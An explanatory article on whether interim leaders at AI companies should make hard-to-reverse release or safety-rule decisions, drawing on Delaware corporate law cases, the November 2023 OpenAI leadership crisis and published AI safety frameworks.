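# Whether interim leaders should make hard-to-reverse safety or release decisions for AI organisations

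## Interim leaders and the decisions in dispute

An interim leader holds a decision-making post temporarily, until the organisation appoints a permanent leader or the usual one returns. Companies that develop and deploy artificial intelligence (AI) have put interim leaders in charge of whole businesses, safety departments and products. These leaders can face the same choices as permanent ones, such as whether to release a model, skip a test or rewrite the company's safety rules. A later leader can quickly reverse some of these choices, but others are hard to reverse. The dispute is over whether interim leaders should make the hard-to-reverse choices, whose approval they need, and whether the next leader must accept the result.

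### Who counts as an interim leader

Most of the research is about chief executives. *The use of an interim CEO during succession episodes and firm performance* (Ballinger and Marcel, 2010) treats a succession as interim when the incumbent has vacated the title and the board has announced no permanent successor but has designated someone "interim CEO", "acting CEO" or an equivalent. "Acting" and "interim" mean the same thing here.

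Interim chief executives at AI companies have served for very different lengths of time. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, resigned in March 2024. The chief operating officer, Shan Shan Wong, and the chief technology officer, Christian Laforte, became joint interim chief executives, as Fortune (2024) reported. They served until the company appointed Prem Akkaraju some months later. At Nvidia, which makes chips for much of the AI industry and publishes its own models, the interim period lasted 11 days. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive while keeping her finance post. The board then reinstated Huang, according to Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO, what lies ahead*.

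Many safety and release decisions fall to people below the chief executive. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has had an interim head of safety systems since July 2026. A temporary holder may also have no temporary title. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took on product responsibilities in April 2026 when Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, went on medical leave, and he kept them when she left the job in July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Even an engineer who runs a deployment team for one eight-hour night shift can take a model offline or let a faulty update through. All of these people are interim leaders because they can make the decision and will soon hand the post to somebody else.

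The successor is the permanent holder who takes over from the interim leader. A predecessor who comes back also counts as a successor, so Huang was both Kress's predecessor and her successor.

Interim chief executives are fairly common and serve briefly. Justus O'Brien, an adviser at an executive-search firm, puts their average stay at nine months or less, against six to seven years for permanent ones, in Russell Reynolds Associates' *How to Succeed as an Interim CEO* (2026). Estimates of how common they are differ. Umoh (2025), in *The rise (and risks) of interim CEO roles*, cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that about a third of new chief executives in the first half of 2025 started on an interim basis, up from 9% a year before. Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership* gives roughly 15% for early 2025. Both estimates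 cover business in general, and neither includes heads of safety. In the Challenger data, only about one in five interim chief executives keeps the job, so most make decisions that someone else will have to carry out.

### Who holds the authority

In an ordinary company, the board of directors appoints the chief executive, delegates the running of the business to that person and keeps certain large decisions for itself. Many AI organisations also have a parent, meaning the company or foundation that controls them, which can change the title and powers of the top job whenever it likes. For example, NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role* reports that in August 2026 Alphabet, the parent of Google, moved Demis Hassabis out of the chief executive's post at its AI unit, Google DeepMind, and gave the daily running of the unit to Koray Kavukcuoglu with the title of senior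 vice president. Alphabet did not describe this as an interim arrangement.

Safety officers run tests, design safeguards and advise on whether a model is fit for release. They usually work under a safety framework, which is the company's written rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Whether a head of safety can block a release or only recommend against it varies by company and from year to year. According to Firstpost's *Who's the boss?*, guidelines that OpenAI published in December 2023 let the chief executive and his team decide on a release and let the board overrule them. In September 2024 the chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee that advises the board on safety, and OpenAI made that committee independent of management, Time reported.

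G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, instead has a governance board of four officers (the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel). Under its framework, the board reviews safety protocols, risk assessments and escalation decisions for all its frontier models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42 75% for its rules on when to proceed and when to stop, and zero for naming a person who owns each risk. This gap matters more when one of the four officers is an interim. A rule that assigns a decision to a post doesn't settle whether an interim holder has the post's full vote, and without a named owner it is harder to establish afterwards who decided.

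Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that different parties in frontier AI hold the ability to build, the ability to check, and the authority to stop. They want each laboratory to publish a map of who holds its main powers and who can override them. An interim leader needs that map more than a permanent chief executive, who has had years to learn the limits by experience.

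### Decisions that a successor cannot take back

A hard-to-reverse decision is one whose effects a later leader cannot undo, or can undo only with great effort or expense or after lasting harm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper about companies delegating their research decisions to AI systems, discusses a related category of go/no-go decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong. Its examples are approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

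The severity of a mistake doesn't determine how hard it is to reverse. A very expensive training run is a severe mistake if the model disappoints, but the interim leader's successor can shelve the model. Relaxing the oversight of AI agents does no immediate harm, and the successor can restore the old rule with a memo, but may be unable to undo what the agents did in the meantime.

The clearest contrast is between open-weight and hosted releases. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the model's trained parameters, or "weights", so anyone can copy and run them. Infobae's *Nvidia lanzará en 2027 Nemotron 4, una IA de código abierto* (2026) explains the term as a model that anyone can download, adapt and run on their own equipment. In a hosted release, the model stays on the company's servers, users reach it through a website or programming interface, and the company can restrict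 or withdraw it.

In June 2024, Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium both as downloadable weights and through the company's own interface and chatbots, The Decoder (2024) reported. The company could later end access through its paid chatbot, but it could not disable copies that people had already downloaded to their own computers.

Hosted access to a model can be cut off and restored across a whole market. In June 2026 the US government blocked two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, on national security grounds, and lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A hosted release isn't fully reversible, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already used it for. But an interim leader's successor can still cut off access to a hosted model, which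 isn't possible after an open-weight release.

Loosening a safety rule means changing it to permit more, for example by dropping a required test. Tightening it means changing it to permit less, for example by holding a model back until it passes an extra test.

### Three positions on what an interim leader should do

Nobody appears to have argued at length about how much an interim leader of an AI company should decide. The positions below come from wider governance practice, and the AI examples are applications of them.

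On the caretaker view, an interim leader should keep to ordinary business, such as serving customers and honouring existing commitments, and leave anything larger for the successor. Many interim chief executives do this without being told to. One quoted by Esade did not want to "commit millions of dollars in spending" just weeks before the permanent appointment. One argument for restraint is fairness to the successor, who will answer for commitments that he or she had no part in making. Another is that the board has not finished choosing the person it trusts with the company's direction. A third is that an interim leader who hopes to keep the job has a motive to produce something visible, such as a launch, before the board decides.

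Nvidia's board took roughly this line in November 2026. Its chair said the board expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap "to continue without interruption", according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Kress herself spoke of "business as usual". On 16 November, four days into her tenure, the company released Nvidia Nemotron for Science, a package with a new open chemistry dataset and recipes for further training of an open model; the date comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026). The package was probably in preparation before Huang left, and there is no sign that Kress had to rule on it. The release still exposes a weakness in the caretaker view, because ordinary business at a company that routinely publishes open material includes acts that nobody can undo.

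Supporters of full powers for interim leaders argue that vacancies last and urgent decisions can arise before a board finds a permanent leader. A model may begin to misbehave in an interim leader's first week, or a competitor's launch or a regulator's deadline may fall during the search. O'Brien's colleague Aimee Williamson describes a struggling company whose board gave its interim chief executive full authority to act decisively. The interim leader carried out a 90-day review and reset expectations inside and outside the company. ASAE's *How Boards and Staff Can Support an Effective Executive Transition*, advice for membership associations, goes further, saying that an interim chief executive often makes hard but necessary decisions so that the permanent one won't have to. Emmett Shear seems to have thought similarly when he took the interim post at OpenAI in November 2023 with a 30-day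 plan that could extend to pushing for changes in governance.

Advocates of full powers can also cite the management scholar Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, who blames some of the poor performance associated with interim chief executives on their limited authority. In his argument, which Becker's Hospital Review's *The problem with interim CEOs* summarises, they avoid risk, the organisation stagnates, and employees grow timid in turn. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because boards often appoint an interim leader when a company is already in trouble, and the trouble may explain both the appointment and the results. Moreover, Williamson's decisive interim had full authority because the board had expressly granted it for a turnaround. Umoh describes the more common situation, in which the interim chief executive inherits a crisis while the board or a hands-on owner keeps the key decisions. The title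 alone therefore often doesn't carry full powers, though advocates may still be right that boards ought to grant them.

On the conditional view, an interim leader may make decisions that a successor can undo, and may tighten safety measures alone, but needs someone else's approval to loosen them in a way that will last. Pausing a hosted model is clearly allowed, while publishing a new model's weights clearly requires approval. This is because a successor can resume a wrongly paused release some weeks late, but cannot correct a wrong decision to publish.

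Rosenbacke and colleagues write about frontier laboratories in general, but much of their reasoning applies to interim leaders. They argue that an irreversible decision can be controlled only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. Their model for stopping is a rocket launch, where every station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch without anyone having to win an argument. Approval requires more, because a named person must own the decision and answer for it later. An interim leader can easily fill the role of calling a stop, but giving approval is awkward for someone who may have left the company before the consequences arrive.

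The conditional view is hard to apply in some cases. Tightening safety can be irreversible, as when an interim head of safety orders the deletion of the only copy of a model. It can also cause harm, for example if the night shift withdraws a hosted model that a hospital has come to rely on. Some changes tighten safety in one respect and loosen it in another, as when a company drops one test and makes another stricter. And if interim leaders classify their own decisions, those who want to act will tend to classify them as reversible.

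### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about a particular decision often run together three questions that have different answers.

An interim leader's authority to make a decision depends on the company's constitution, the board's resolutions, the safety framework and the mandate, which is the written statement of what the interim leader may decide, for how long and with whose approval. Being right about a decision does not give someone the authority to make it. For example, a shift lead who correctly judges that a model is dangerous may still have no authority to do more than telephone someone senior.

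Whether an interim leader should make a decision is a matter of judgement, and the question arises only if they have the authority to make it. An interim chief executive with full formal powers might still do better to leave an open-weight release to a successor who starts on Monday, but would be foolish to leave a security hole open until then.

A new chief executive can usually change a policy that an interim one adopted, unless a contract or a regulator prevents it, but some decisions bind successors in practice whatever the rules are. Laforte announced the release of the weights for Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 Medium while he was interim co-chief executive. By early July 2024, with Akkaraju in charge, the company had put the same weights under a new licence, according to the edited version of Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*. In October it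 conceded that the June release "didn't fully meet our standards" and released a newer version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases next-gen open-source Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024). The new leadership could change the terms, criticise the model and replace it, but could not recall copies that had already been downloaded. The complaint seems to have been about quality, which the company could address with a better model. A better model would not have helped if the published weights had been dangerous.

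## Setting an interim chief executive's powers

An interim chief executive's authority to publish a model's weights or drop a safety test depends first on the powers the board has given the post. Company law has few rules specifically for interim leaders, so these powers are set mostly by the company's bylaws (its internal rules), the board's resolutions and any mandate the board has written. The law described here is that of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. British companies such as Stability AI are subject to UK company law.

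### What a chief executive can do by default

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Under section 142, the bylaws or a board resolution set the duties of officers, such as the chief executive. The statute does not list a chief executive's powers or create a separate category for interim chief executives.

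The bylaws also determine who fills a vacancy, and if they don't specify, the board does. A parent company can't fill the vacancy merely because it owns most of the subsidiary's shares. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a Delaware ruling against a shareholder who tried to make such an appointment. Shareholders can amend bylaws, but they can't use that power to take over management from the directors. A parent can usually get the interim chief executive it wants at a subsidiary, but it has to persuade the subsidiary's directors or replace them.

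The parent's executives also have limited powers over a subsidiary. The law firm Morris James reports a case in which a parent's president and chief executive tried to remove a member of a subsidiary's board, relying partly on the general powers of a company president. The court held the removal invalid. The parent's board had full authority but had delegated only some of it, which didn't include the power to remove the subsidiary's directors.

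In law, actual authority is the power that a company has really given someone. It is express if the bylaws, a resolution or a superior's instruction confers it, and implied if it follows from the nature of the job or the company's past practice. A chief executive's implied authority normally covers ordinary business but not extraordinary business. In 1940 a Delaware court said that a president has "more or less limited powers" in the usual and ordinary business of the company. The phrase came up again in a dispute, published by the Delaware Courts, over whether a president could hire lawyers for the company without asking the board. The president's opponent argued from the phrase that the authority is only presumed and is limited in scope.

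If a company presents someone as its chief executive, an outsider who reasonably relies on that can often hold the company to a contract that person signs, even one the board had privately forbidden. This is called apparent authority. If an interim chief executive signs a three-year deal for data-centre capacity that breaks a spending limit the supplier had never heard of, the company is probably bound, and the board's complaint is against the interim leader. However, *The Ties That Bind* (2021), a note for merger lawyers, cites a line of cases under which a chief executive acting alone can't commit the company to a merger or another deal that needs the board's approval.

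Ratification is a body's later approval of an act that someone did without its authority. Boards use it to correct honest mistakes, and it can make an unauthorised contract valid.

If the board doesn't specify an interim chief executive's powers, the leader's legal authority will have little to do with whether a decision can be undone. Courts distinguish ordinary from extraordinary business, but they developed that distinction for contracts, debts and company sales, and it fits AI releases badly. At a company that publishes open models every month, publishing another looks like ordinary business, so an interim chief executive probably has the authority to approve it, although nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Switching off the company's main product for a week looks far more unusual, yet the successor can switch it back on.

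### The Curtiss-Wright case

A long American lawsuit over health insurance shows how a court works out who had the authority to decide for a company when the company's records are poor. In early 1983 the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright issued a revised description of its retiree health plan, with a new provision that ended coverage for retirees of any plant that closed. Later that year it closed its plant at Wood-Ridge, New Jersey, and an executive vice president, Richard Sprigle, wrote to tell the plant's retirees that their benefits were ending. They sued in 1984.

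Federal law required Curtiss-Wright's benefit plan to have a procedure for amendments and a way of identifying who could make them. The plan stated only that "the Company" could amend it. The trial court held that this was not a procedure and ordered the company to pay $2,681,086 in back benefits, and the appeal court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Curtiss-Wright Corp. v. Schoonejongen* (1995). It held that a plan can simply name the company, because ordinary company law determines which people may decide on its behalf. The lower courts still had to find out who at Curtiss-Wright had held the power to amend the plan, and whether that person had approved the disputed amendment.

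This was hard to establish. The benefits manager and the company's labour lawyer had drafted the provision, and both thought they were clarifying the plan rather than changing it. No document put anyone in charge of amendments. T. Roland Berner, who had been chairman, chief executive and president at the same time, had died in 1990.

Circuit Judge Seitz (1998), in *Schoonejongen v. Curtiss-Wright Corp*, concluded that the board could amend the plan itself or delegate the job. The bylaws gave the chief executive, Berner, "general and active control" of the business, and his powers included setting employees' pay, so he could change a benefit without asking the directors. He could also delegate that power to a subordinate, even orally. Several witnesses said that he had given it to Charles Ehinger, the executive vice president who had signed the plan's founding document in 1976 and whose managers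 had amended it in 1978 and 1981. Ehinger testified that he had approved the 1983 provision too, and the labour lawyer backed him up. The retirees had no evidence to the contrary, so the company won, 14 years after they had sued.

The retirees had argued that ending people's medical cover was extraordinary and needed a board vote. Seitz answered that the board had let managers create the plan without a vote, so it could hardly have thought that changing the plan was too big a decision for managers. Whether a decision is ordinary therefore depends partly on the company's past practice. By the same reasoning, if an AI company's directors have never voted on a release, they have helped to make releases ordinary decisions, and an interim chief executive inherits that practice.

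The company could easily have lost, because both sides accepted that the provision would not have been a valid act of the company on any theory of delegation if the two drafters had acted without Ehinger's authorisation. A similar problem could arise at an AI company if two employees reword a testing requirement during a vacancy and regard the edit as a clarification. Years later, somebody may have to prove that a person with the right authority knew about the change and agreed to it.

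Curtiss-Wright's board had also tried to ratify the 1983 change, passing a resolution in November 1990 that approved it retroactively. The appeal court refused to give the resolution that effect, because a later approval can't defeat rights that outsiders have acquired in the meantime. If an interim chief executive released model weights, a later board vote could settle who answers for the decision, but the downloaded copies would exist whether the directors approved the release or condemned it.

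The outcome should give an interim leader only limited reassurance. Ehinger's authority rested on years of practice that colleagues could describe under oath. An interim chief executive in the second week of the job has no such record and may have to rely entirely on the bylaws, which may be worded less generously than Curtiss-Wright's.

The Supreme Court remarked that companies can write detailed rules about who decides, which can prevent expensive lawsuits, or vague ones, which leave more flexibility, but that they are bound by whatever level of detail they choose. That choice is difficult when the chief executive is permanent, but a board gives up very little by being specific about an interim chief executive's powers, since the rules can lapse when the appointment ends.

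### Whether the word "interim" reduces the powers

If a board names someone interim chief executive and says nothing more, that person most likely has all the powers that the bylaws give the chief executive. Under section 142, an officer, whether interim or permanent, serves until a successor takes over or until he or she resigns or is removed. A permanent chief executive can therefore lose the job overnight too. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a Delaware court upheld the suspension and dismissal of the long-serving head of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, and it describes the board's latitude to remove executives as wide. If insecure tenure doesn't reduce a permanent chief executive's authority, it is hard to see why it should reduce an interim chief executive's.

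However, a court could treat the word "interim" as evidence of what the board intended, especially if the directors announced at the time that they only wanted someone to keep things running. A supplier dealing with an interim chief executive also has more reason than usual to ask whether the board knows about a ten-year contract. No Delaware decision seems to have settled the point.

The nearest case concerns Alphonso, a start-up majority-owned by LG Electronics that makes software to recognise what people are watching on television. The founders kept the right to name three directors as long as at least one founder worked there, and Alphonso had promised to take all reasonable steps to protect that right. According to McCarter & English's *When Actions or Inactions Fail to Meet a Contractual Reasonable Efforts Obligation*, LG later wanted to remove the founders. Alphonso's board could dismiss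 executive officers and highly paid staff, but two of the founders were neither, and only the company could dismiss them. In December 2022 the board dismissed the other founders, an interim chief executive arrived and dismissed those two, and LG then removed the founders' three directors.

The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, treated the interim chief executive's dismissals as Alphonso's own acts. It found that the board had appointed him "as a warm body to do the dirty work that it could not". He admitted that LG's direction was his only basis for the dismissals. The court therefore concluded that Alphonso had broken its promise to the founders and that the removal of their directors was invalid. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Lee v. Chordia* (2025).

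The court didn't have to decide whether an interim chief executive has narrower powers than a permanent one, but nothing in its reasoning suggests so. A parent company can't avoid a company's obligations by having a temporary leader break them. The interim chief executive had the authority to dismiss the two founders in the company's name, but doing so without considering what the company had promised them was still a breach. An AI company may have made promises to customers or regulators about safety testing, so an interim leader whom the parent tells to skip a test should check for such promises before obeying.

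### OpenAI from 17 to 22 November 2023

OpenAI had two interim chief executives in five days. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account written soon afterwards, says that the management team learned of the dismissal from the public announcement. Greg Brockman, the president, was removed as chairman of the board and resigned the same day. Three senior researchers and dozens of other staff also left.

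Murati held the post for two days and spent them trying to reverse the decision that had put her there. Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, relays reports that she was working to rehire both Altman and Brockman. She later explained her reasons in recorded testimony under oath, which a federal court in Oakland heard on 6 May 2026 as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She accused Altman of telling different people opposite things. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she wanted him to stay, pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and believed that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

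Murati also turned to people outside the company. Financial Express' *My concern with Sam was…* reports that text messages presented in court showed her coordinating communications with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, whom she called a "voice of reason". Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran the data centres it depended on, but had no seat on its board. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian summary of the testimony, adds that she feared researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI, and that a key part of her plan was to rally staff around big partners such as Microsoft and Salesforce.

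In June 2026 Murati told a conference in San Francisco that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated had she not acted fast, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. The article also reports that the board replaced her once she set about bringing Altman back. It quotes sworn evidence from Helen Toner, then a director, that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow without realising that she was deciding it. A jury rejected Musk's suit later in May, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Neither woman's account is neutral, because both took part in the dispute they describe.

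On Sunday 19 November the directors offered the job to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who accepted after a few hours' thought. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* reproduces the post he wrote that night explaining his decision. He had checked the reasons for Altman's removal before accepting, and wrote that the board did not remove Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. He also wrote that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

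Shear planned three steps for his first 30 days: hiring an independent investigator to report on the events leading up to his appointment; speaking to staff, partners, investors and customers and sharing what he learned; and reforming the management team after the departures. Changes to the company's governance might follow, depending on the results. Shear had publicly favoured slowing down work on advanced AI, but his plan did not include a pause in training or releases.

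Shear never got to carry it out. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Shear also threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. The press reported at the time that the directors had approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about a merger, which never happened. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that a new board would replace most of the old one. Taylor (2023) reports in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement* that Shear wrote he was "deeply pleased", after about 72 hours of work.

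| Decision | Who was behind it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing Altman | The board | Carried out on 17 November, reversed on 21 November |
| Rehiring Altman and Brockman | Murati | Attempted; the board replaced her first |
| Independent investigation, management reform, possible governance changes | Shear | Announced as a plan; he left within days |
| Merger with Anthropic | The board, according to press reports | An approach only |
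| Replacing most of the board | The directors, under pressure from staff and investors | Carried out; only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat |

Neither Murati nor Shear releases a model or changes a safety rule in any of these accounts, so the crisis is poor evidence of how interim leaders handle such decisions when they have time. The directors made the most lasting decision when they gave up their seats. The company formally reversed Altman's dismissal within the week, but it still left behind resignations and lost trust.

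The crisis is better evidence of how weak an interim leader's position becomes when the directors who appointed them are in trouble. The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive throughout, and Murati and Shear each held the title without dispute. But the staff were ready to leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. A mandate could have specified what each interim leader was free to do while the board lasted and what would happen to pending decisions if the board fell, but it couldn't have supplied the support that the board lacked.

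### What a mandate should contain

A mandate can be a single page, which the board should adopt by formal resolution and the interim leader should accept in writing. Curtiss-Wright's oral delegation to a manager proved valid only after years of depositions. Duane Morris' *When Is a Founder a Director* (2026), a commentary on a Delaware ruling of that July, warns that an oral promise isn't enough to create a board seat, and that companies should keep officers' roles distinct from directors' roles. An interim chief executive who isn't a director has no vote when the board decides on a release.

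The mandate first sets the term, with a start date, an end date and any event that ends it early, such as the successor's arrival. Under Delaware's default rule, an officer stays in office until replaced, so an appointment without an end date can last a year while people wait for a decision about the permanent post. But if a fixed term expires before the board has chosen anyone, the company may have no one who can sign for it. The mandate can avoid this by letting the interim leader handle only routine business after the end date until the board renews the appointment.

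The mandate should also cover what the previous leader may still do. When Shear took over, Axios could not establish Murati's status, and staff may have been equally unsure whose instructions to follow. The problem is worse with a leader on medical leave who still answers messages. If the absent chief executive and the acting one give an engineer different answers, the engineer shouldn't have to work out which of them can approve a release.

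The next part of the mandate lists the reserved matters, which are decisions the interim chief executive can't make alone. At an AI company these would include publishing weights, loosening a safety rule for longer than the interim leader's term, deleting the only copy of a model, and selling or merging the business. Safety frameworks may also require approvals that the mandate can't waive. Without a list, the company has to rely on the distinction between ordinary and extraordinary business, and it may not learn where that line falls until there is a lawsuit.

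If a board feels strongly that an interim chief executive should not make a particular decision, it should name that decision, however obvious the prohibition seems. The attempt to rehire Altman shows why. Only OpenAI's board could make him chief executive again, but hiring staff is ordinary business, and Taylor mentions reports that Murati meant to bring Altman and Brockman back "in some capacity". She might well have been within her powers to give Altman a senior research job, even though the directors had just dismissed him. No public account mentions a written instruction against it.

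The mandate should also name a director whom the interim leader can call, and a deputy for when that director is unavailable. Whoever answers needs the power to approve a decision. A board that acts without a meeting normally needs every member's written consent, which is slow to get in an emergency. Under the Delaware Code, however, a board can give most of its powers to a committee of just one or two directors, though not the power to amend the bylaws or approve matters that the statute requires to be put to shareholders. A standing committee of two could therefore decide on a release at short notice, even at night.

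If nobody is named, the interim leader will tend to turn to whoever answers. Murati exchanged messages with the head of the company's largest investor, and Alphonso's interim chief executive followed the majority owner. Both may have sincerely thought this was right, but an investor or parent company has its own interests, and owning shares doesn't give it the board's authority. Naming a stand-in by rank doesn't work well either. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes a company whose articles let its vice presidents act in order of seniority when the president was absent. The company may have had two vice presidents, and its records didn't show which was senior, so a court had to resolve the matter.

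Spending limits, the most familiar part of a mandate, should cover a contract's length as well as its price, because a cheap five-year deal binds the successor for longer than an expensive one-month deal. A limit doesn't protect the company against a supplier who doesn't know about it, so the board should tell the main suppliers about the limit or require a second signature on large contracts.

Release limits can follow the same pattern. The board might let the interim leader approve updates to hosted models that have passed the usual tests, but require its own approval for a new model or any publication of weights. Boards can't assume that they will be told about a release. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified in the Musk trial that the board had voiced extreme concern about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. OpenAI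 had a permanent chief executive at the time, but an interim one who followed the same custom could release a model in good faith and learn only afterwards that the directors had expected to be told.

Approvals should come in writing from the person who gives them. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Whether or not her account is accurate, an interim chief executive is badly placed to check such a claim, because he or she may not know the lawyers or the usual procedure. A rule against acting on second-hand approvals would add little work, since confirming an approval takes one email.

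The hardest clause to write covers a board that is itself about to change. Vice Chancellor Laster (2013) decided such a case in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*. In November 2012 the board of Allegro, a Texan software company, replaced its founder and chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, with one of its own directors, Raymond Hood. Klaassen still controlled most of the votes, and the following year he claimed that he was still chief executive and purported to remove two directors and fill three seats. In October 2013, more than 11 months after the replacement, the court ruled that Hood was chief executive and that Klaassen had validly removed only one director and filled only one seat. While the case was pending, anyone who needed the board's approval could not be certain who was on the board.

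Allegro's shareholder agreement also tied one board seat to the chief executive's post and let the chief executive propose two outside directors. If an AI company has a similar agreement, appointing an interim leader might unintentionally give that person a board vote and a say in the board's membership. The mandate should address both powers expressly, but it can't override a shareholder agreement, so the parties may have to amend that too.

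A board can also shrink until it can't act. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020), George Farley was the principal executive officer of a small defence company and one of its two directors. The other director resigned in February 2016, and the seven people Farley asked to join the board all declined. He then issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary, signing as sole director. His lawyers had advised that the form of his minutes would be fine if the board consisted of one person, but the board had three seats, and the bylaws required a majority of the seats for a valid meeting. In August 2020 the court held that his acts were invalid. It added that a court could still validate them under section 205 of the statute, because the company had the power to issue shares and pay salaries and only the authorisation had failed.

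In a similar crisis, an interim chief executive might publish a model's weights with approval from the only remaining director. Even if a court repaired that approval four years later, it couldn't retrieve the weights. The mandate should therefore let the interim leader keep routine powers if directors resign or their seats are in dispute, but make reserved matters wait until there is a board whose membership nobody seriously contests. It should also require the interim leader to give incoming directors a list of all pending requests, so that an approval promised by the old board isn't treated as the new board's.

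## Whose approval a release or a safety rule change needs

Whatever mandate a board gives an interim leader, the company's safety framework may already assign a release or safety decision to someone else. The frameworks of the large AI developers cover who judges whether a model is safe enough to release and, less consistently, who can change the standard for judging it. Interim leaders need to know both, because someone who can't get a release approved under the current rules may try to change the rules instead.

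OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that assign decisions to posts or committees. None of these frameworks has a specific rule for a post that is vacant or filled temporarily.

### OpenAI's leadership, advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The company publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy regulators in California and the European Union. When that document appeared in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

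The Safety Advisory Group is a committee of safety leaders from different OpenAI departments. It reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough and recommends deploying the model, testing it further or protecting it better. Under the Preparedness Framework, this advice goes to OpenAI's leadership "for final decisions", and the leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". An appendix defines the leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

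An interim chief executive with the full powers of the post could therefore reject the group's advice and release a model. The designation clause also lets a permanent chief executive going on leave hand release decisions to a deputy without asking the board. Both results are reasonable for routine launches, but they also let one temporary person decide on a launch that nobody can undo.

The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's board set up in May 2024, sits above the leadership. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) gave the committee "oversight of major model releases". Oversight is weaker than approval because it lets directors examine a decision without requiring management to wait for their agreement.

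The committee can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. An interim chief executive can't override such an order. The committee has these powers under agreements OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it reorganised its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The agreements also keep the committee at the Foundation.

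However, the committee has to know about a release before it can halt it. OpenAI's directors have complained of learning about a launch too late, as the testimony about ChatGPT shows. During a vacancy, the release limits in the mandate can prevent this by requiring the committee to confirm in writing that it doesn't object.

OpenAI's procedure for changing its rules gives the directors less control than they might expect. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the people who may propose an update are the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The framework doesn't reserve this right for permanent holders of these posts, so OpenAI's interim head of safety systems can start a change. In December 2025 the company was looking for a head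 of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). While that post is vacant, several other people can still propose a looser rule, but the company lacks one of the people best placed to object to it.

The legal department then runs the process. Material updates go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for compliance in the EU. The passage is headed "Update and approval process", but it doesn't name an approver or require the directors to see an update before it takes effect.

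The Preparedness Framework is clearer about who approves changes to it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and OpenAI's leadership decides, as with releases, but the board can reverse the decision. An interim chief executive could therefore loosen the company's main safety framework before the directors had voted on the change. If the company released a model that the old rule would have blocked before the board acted, the reversal would come too late.

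### Anthropic's two officers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, lets two officers approve a release but allows only the board to approve a change to the policy.

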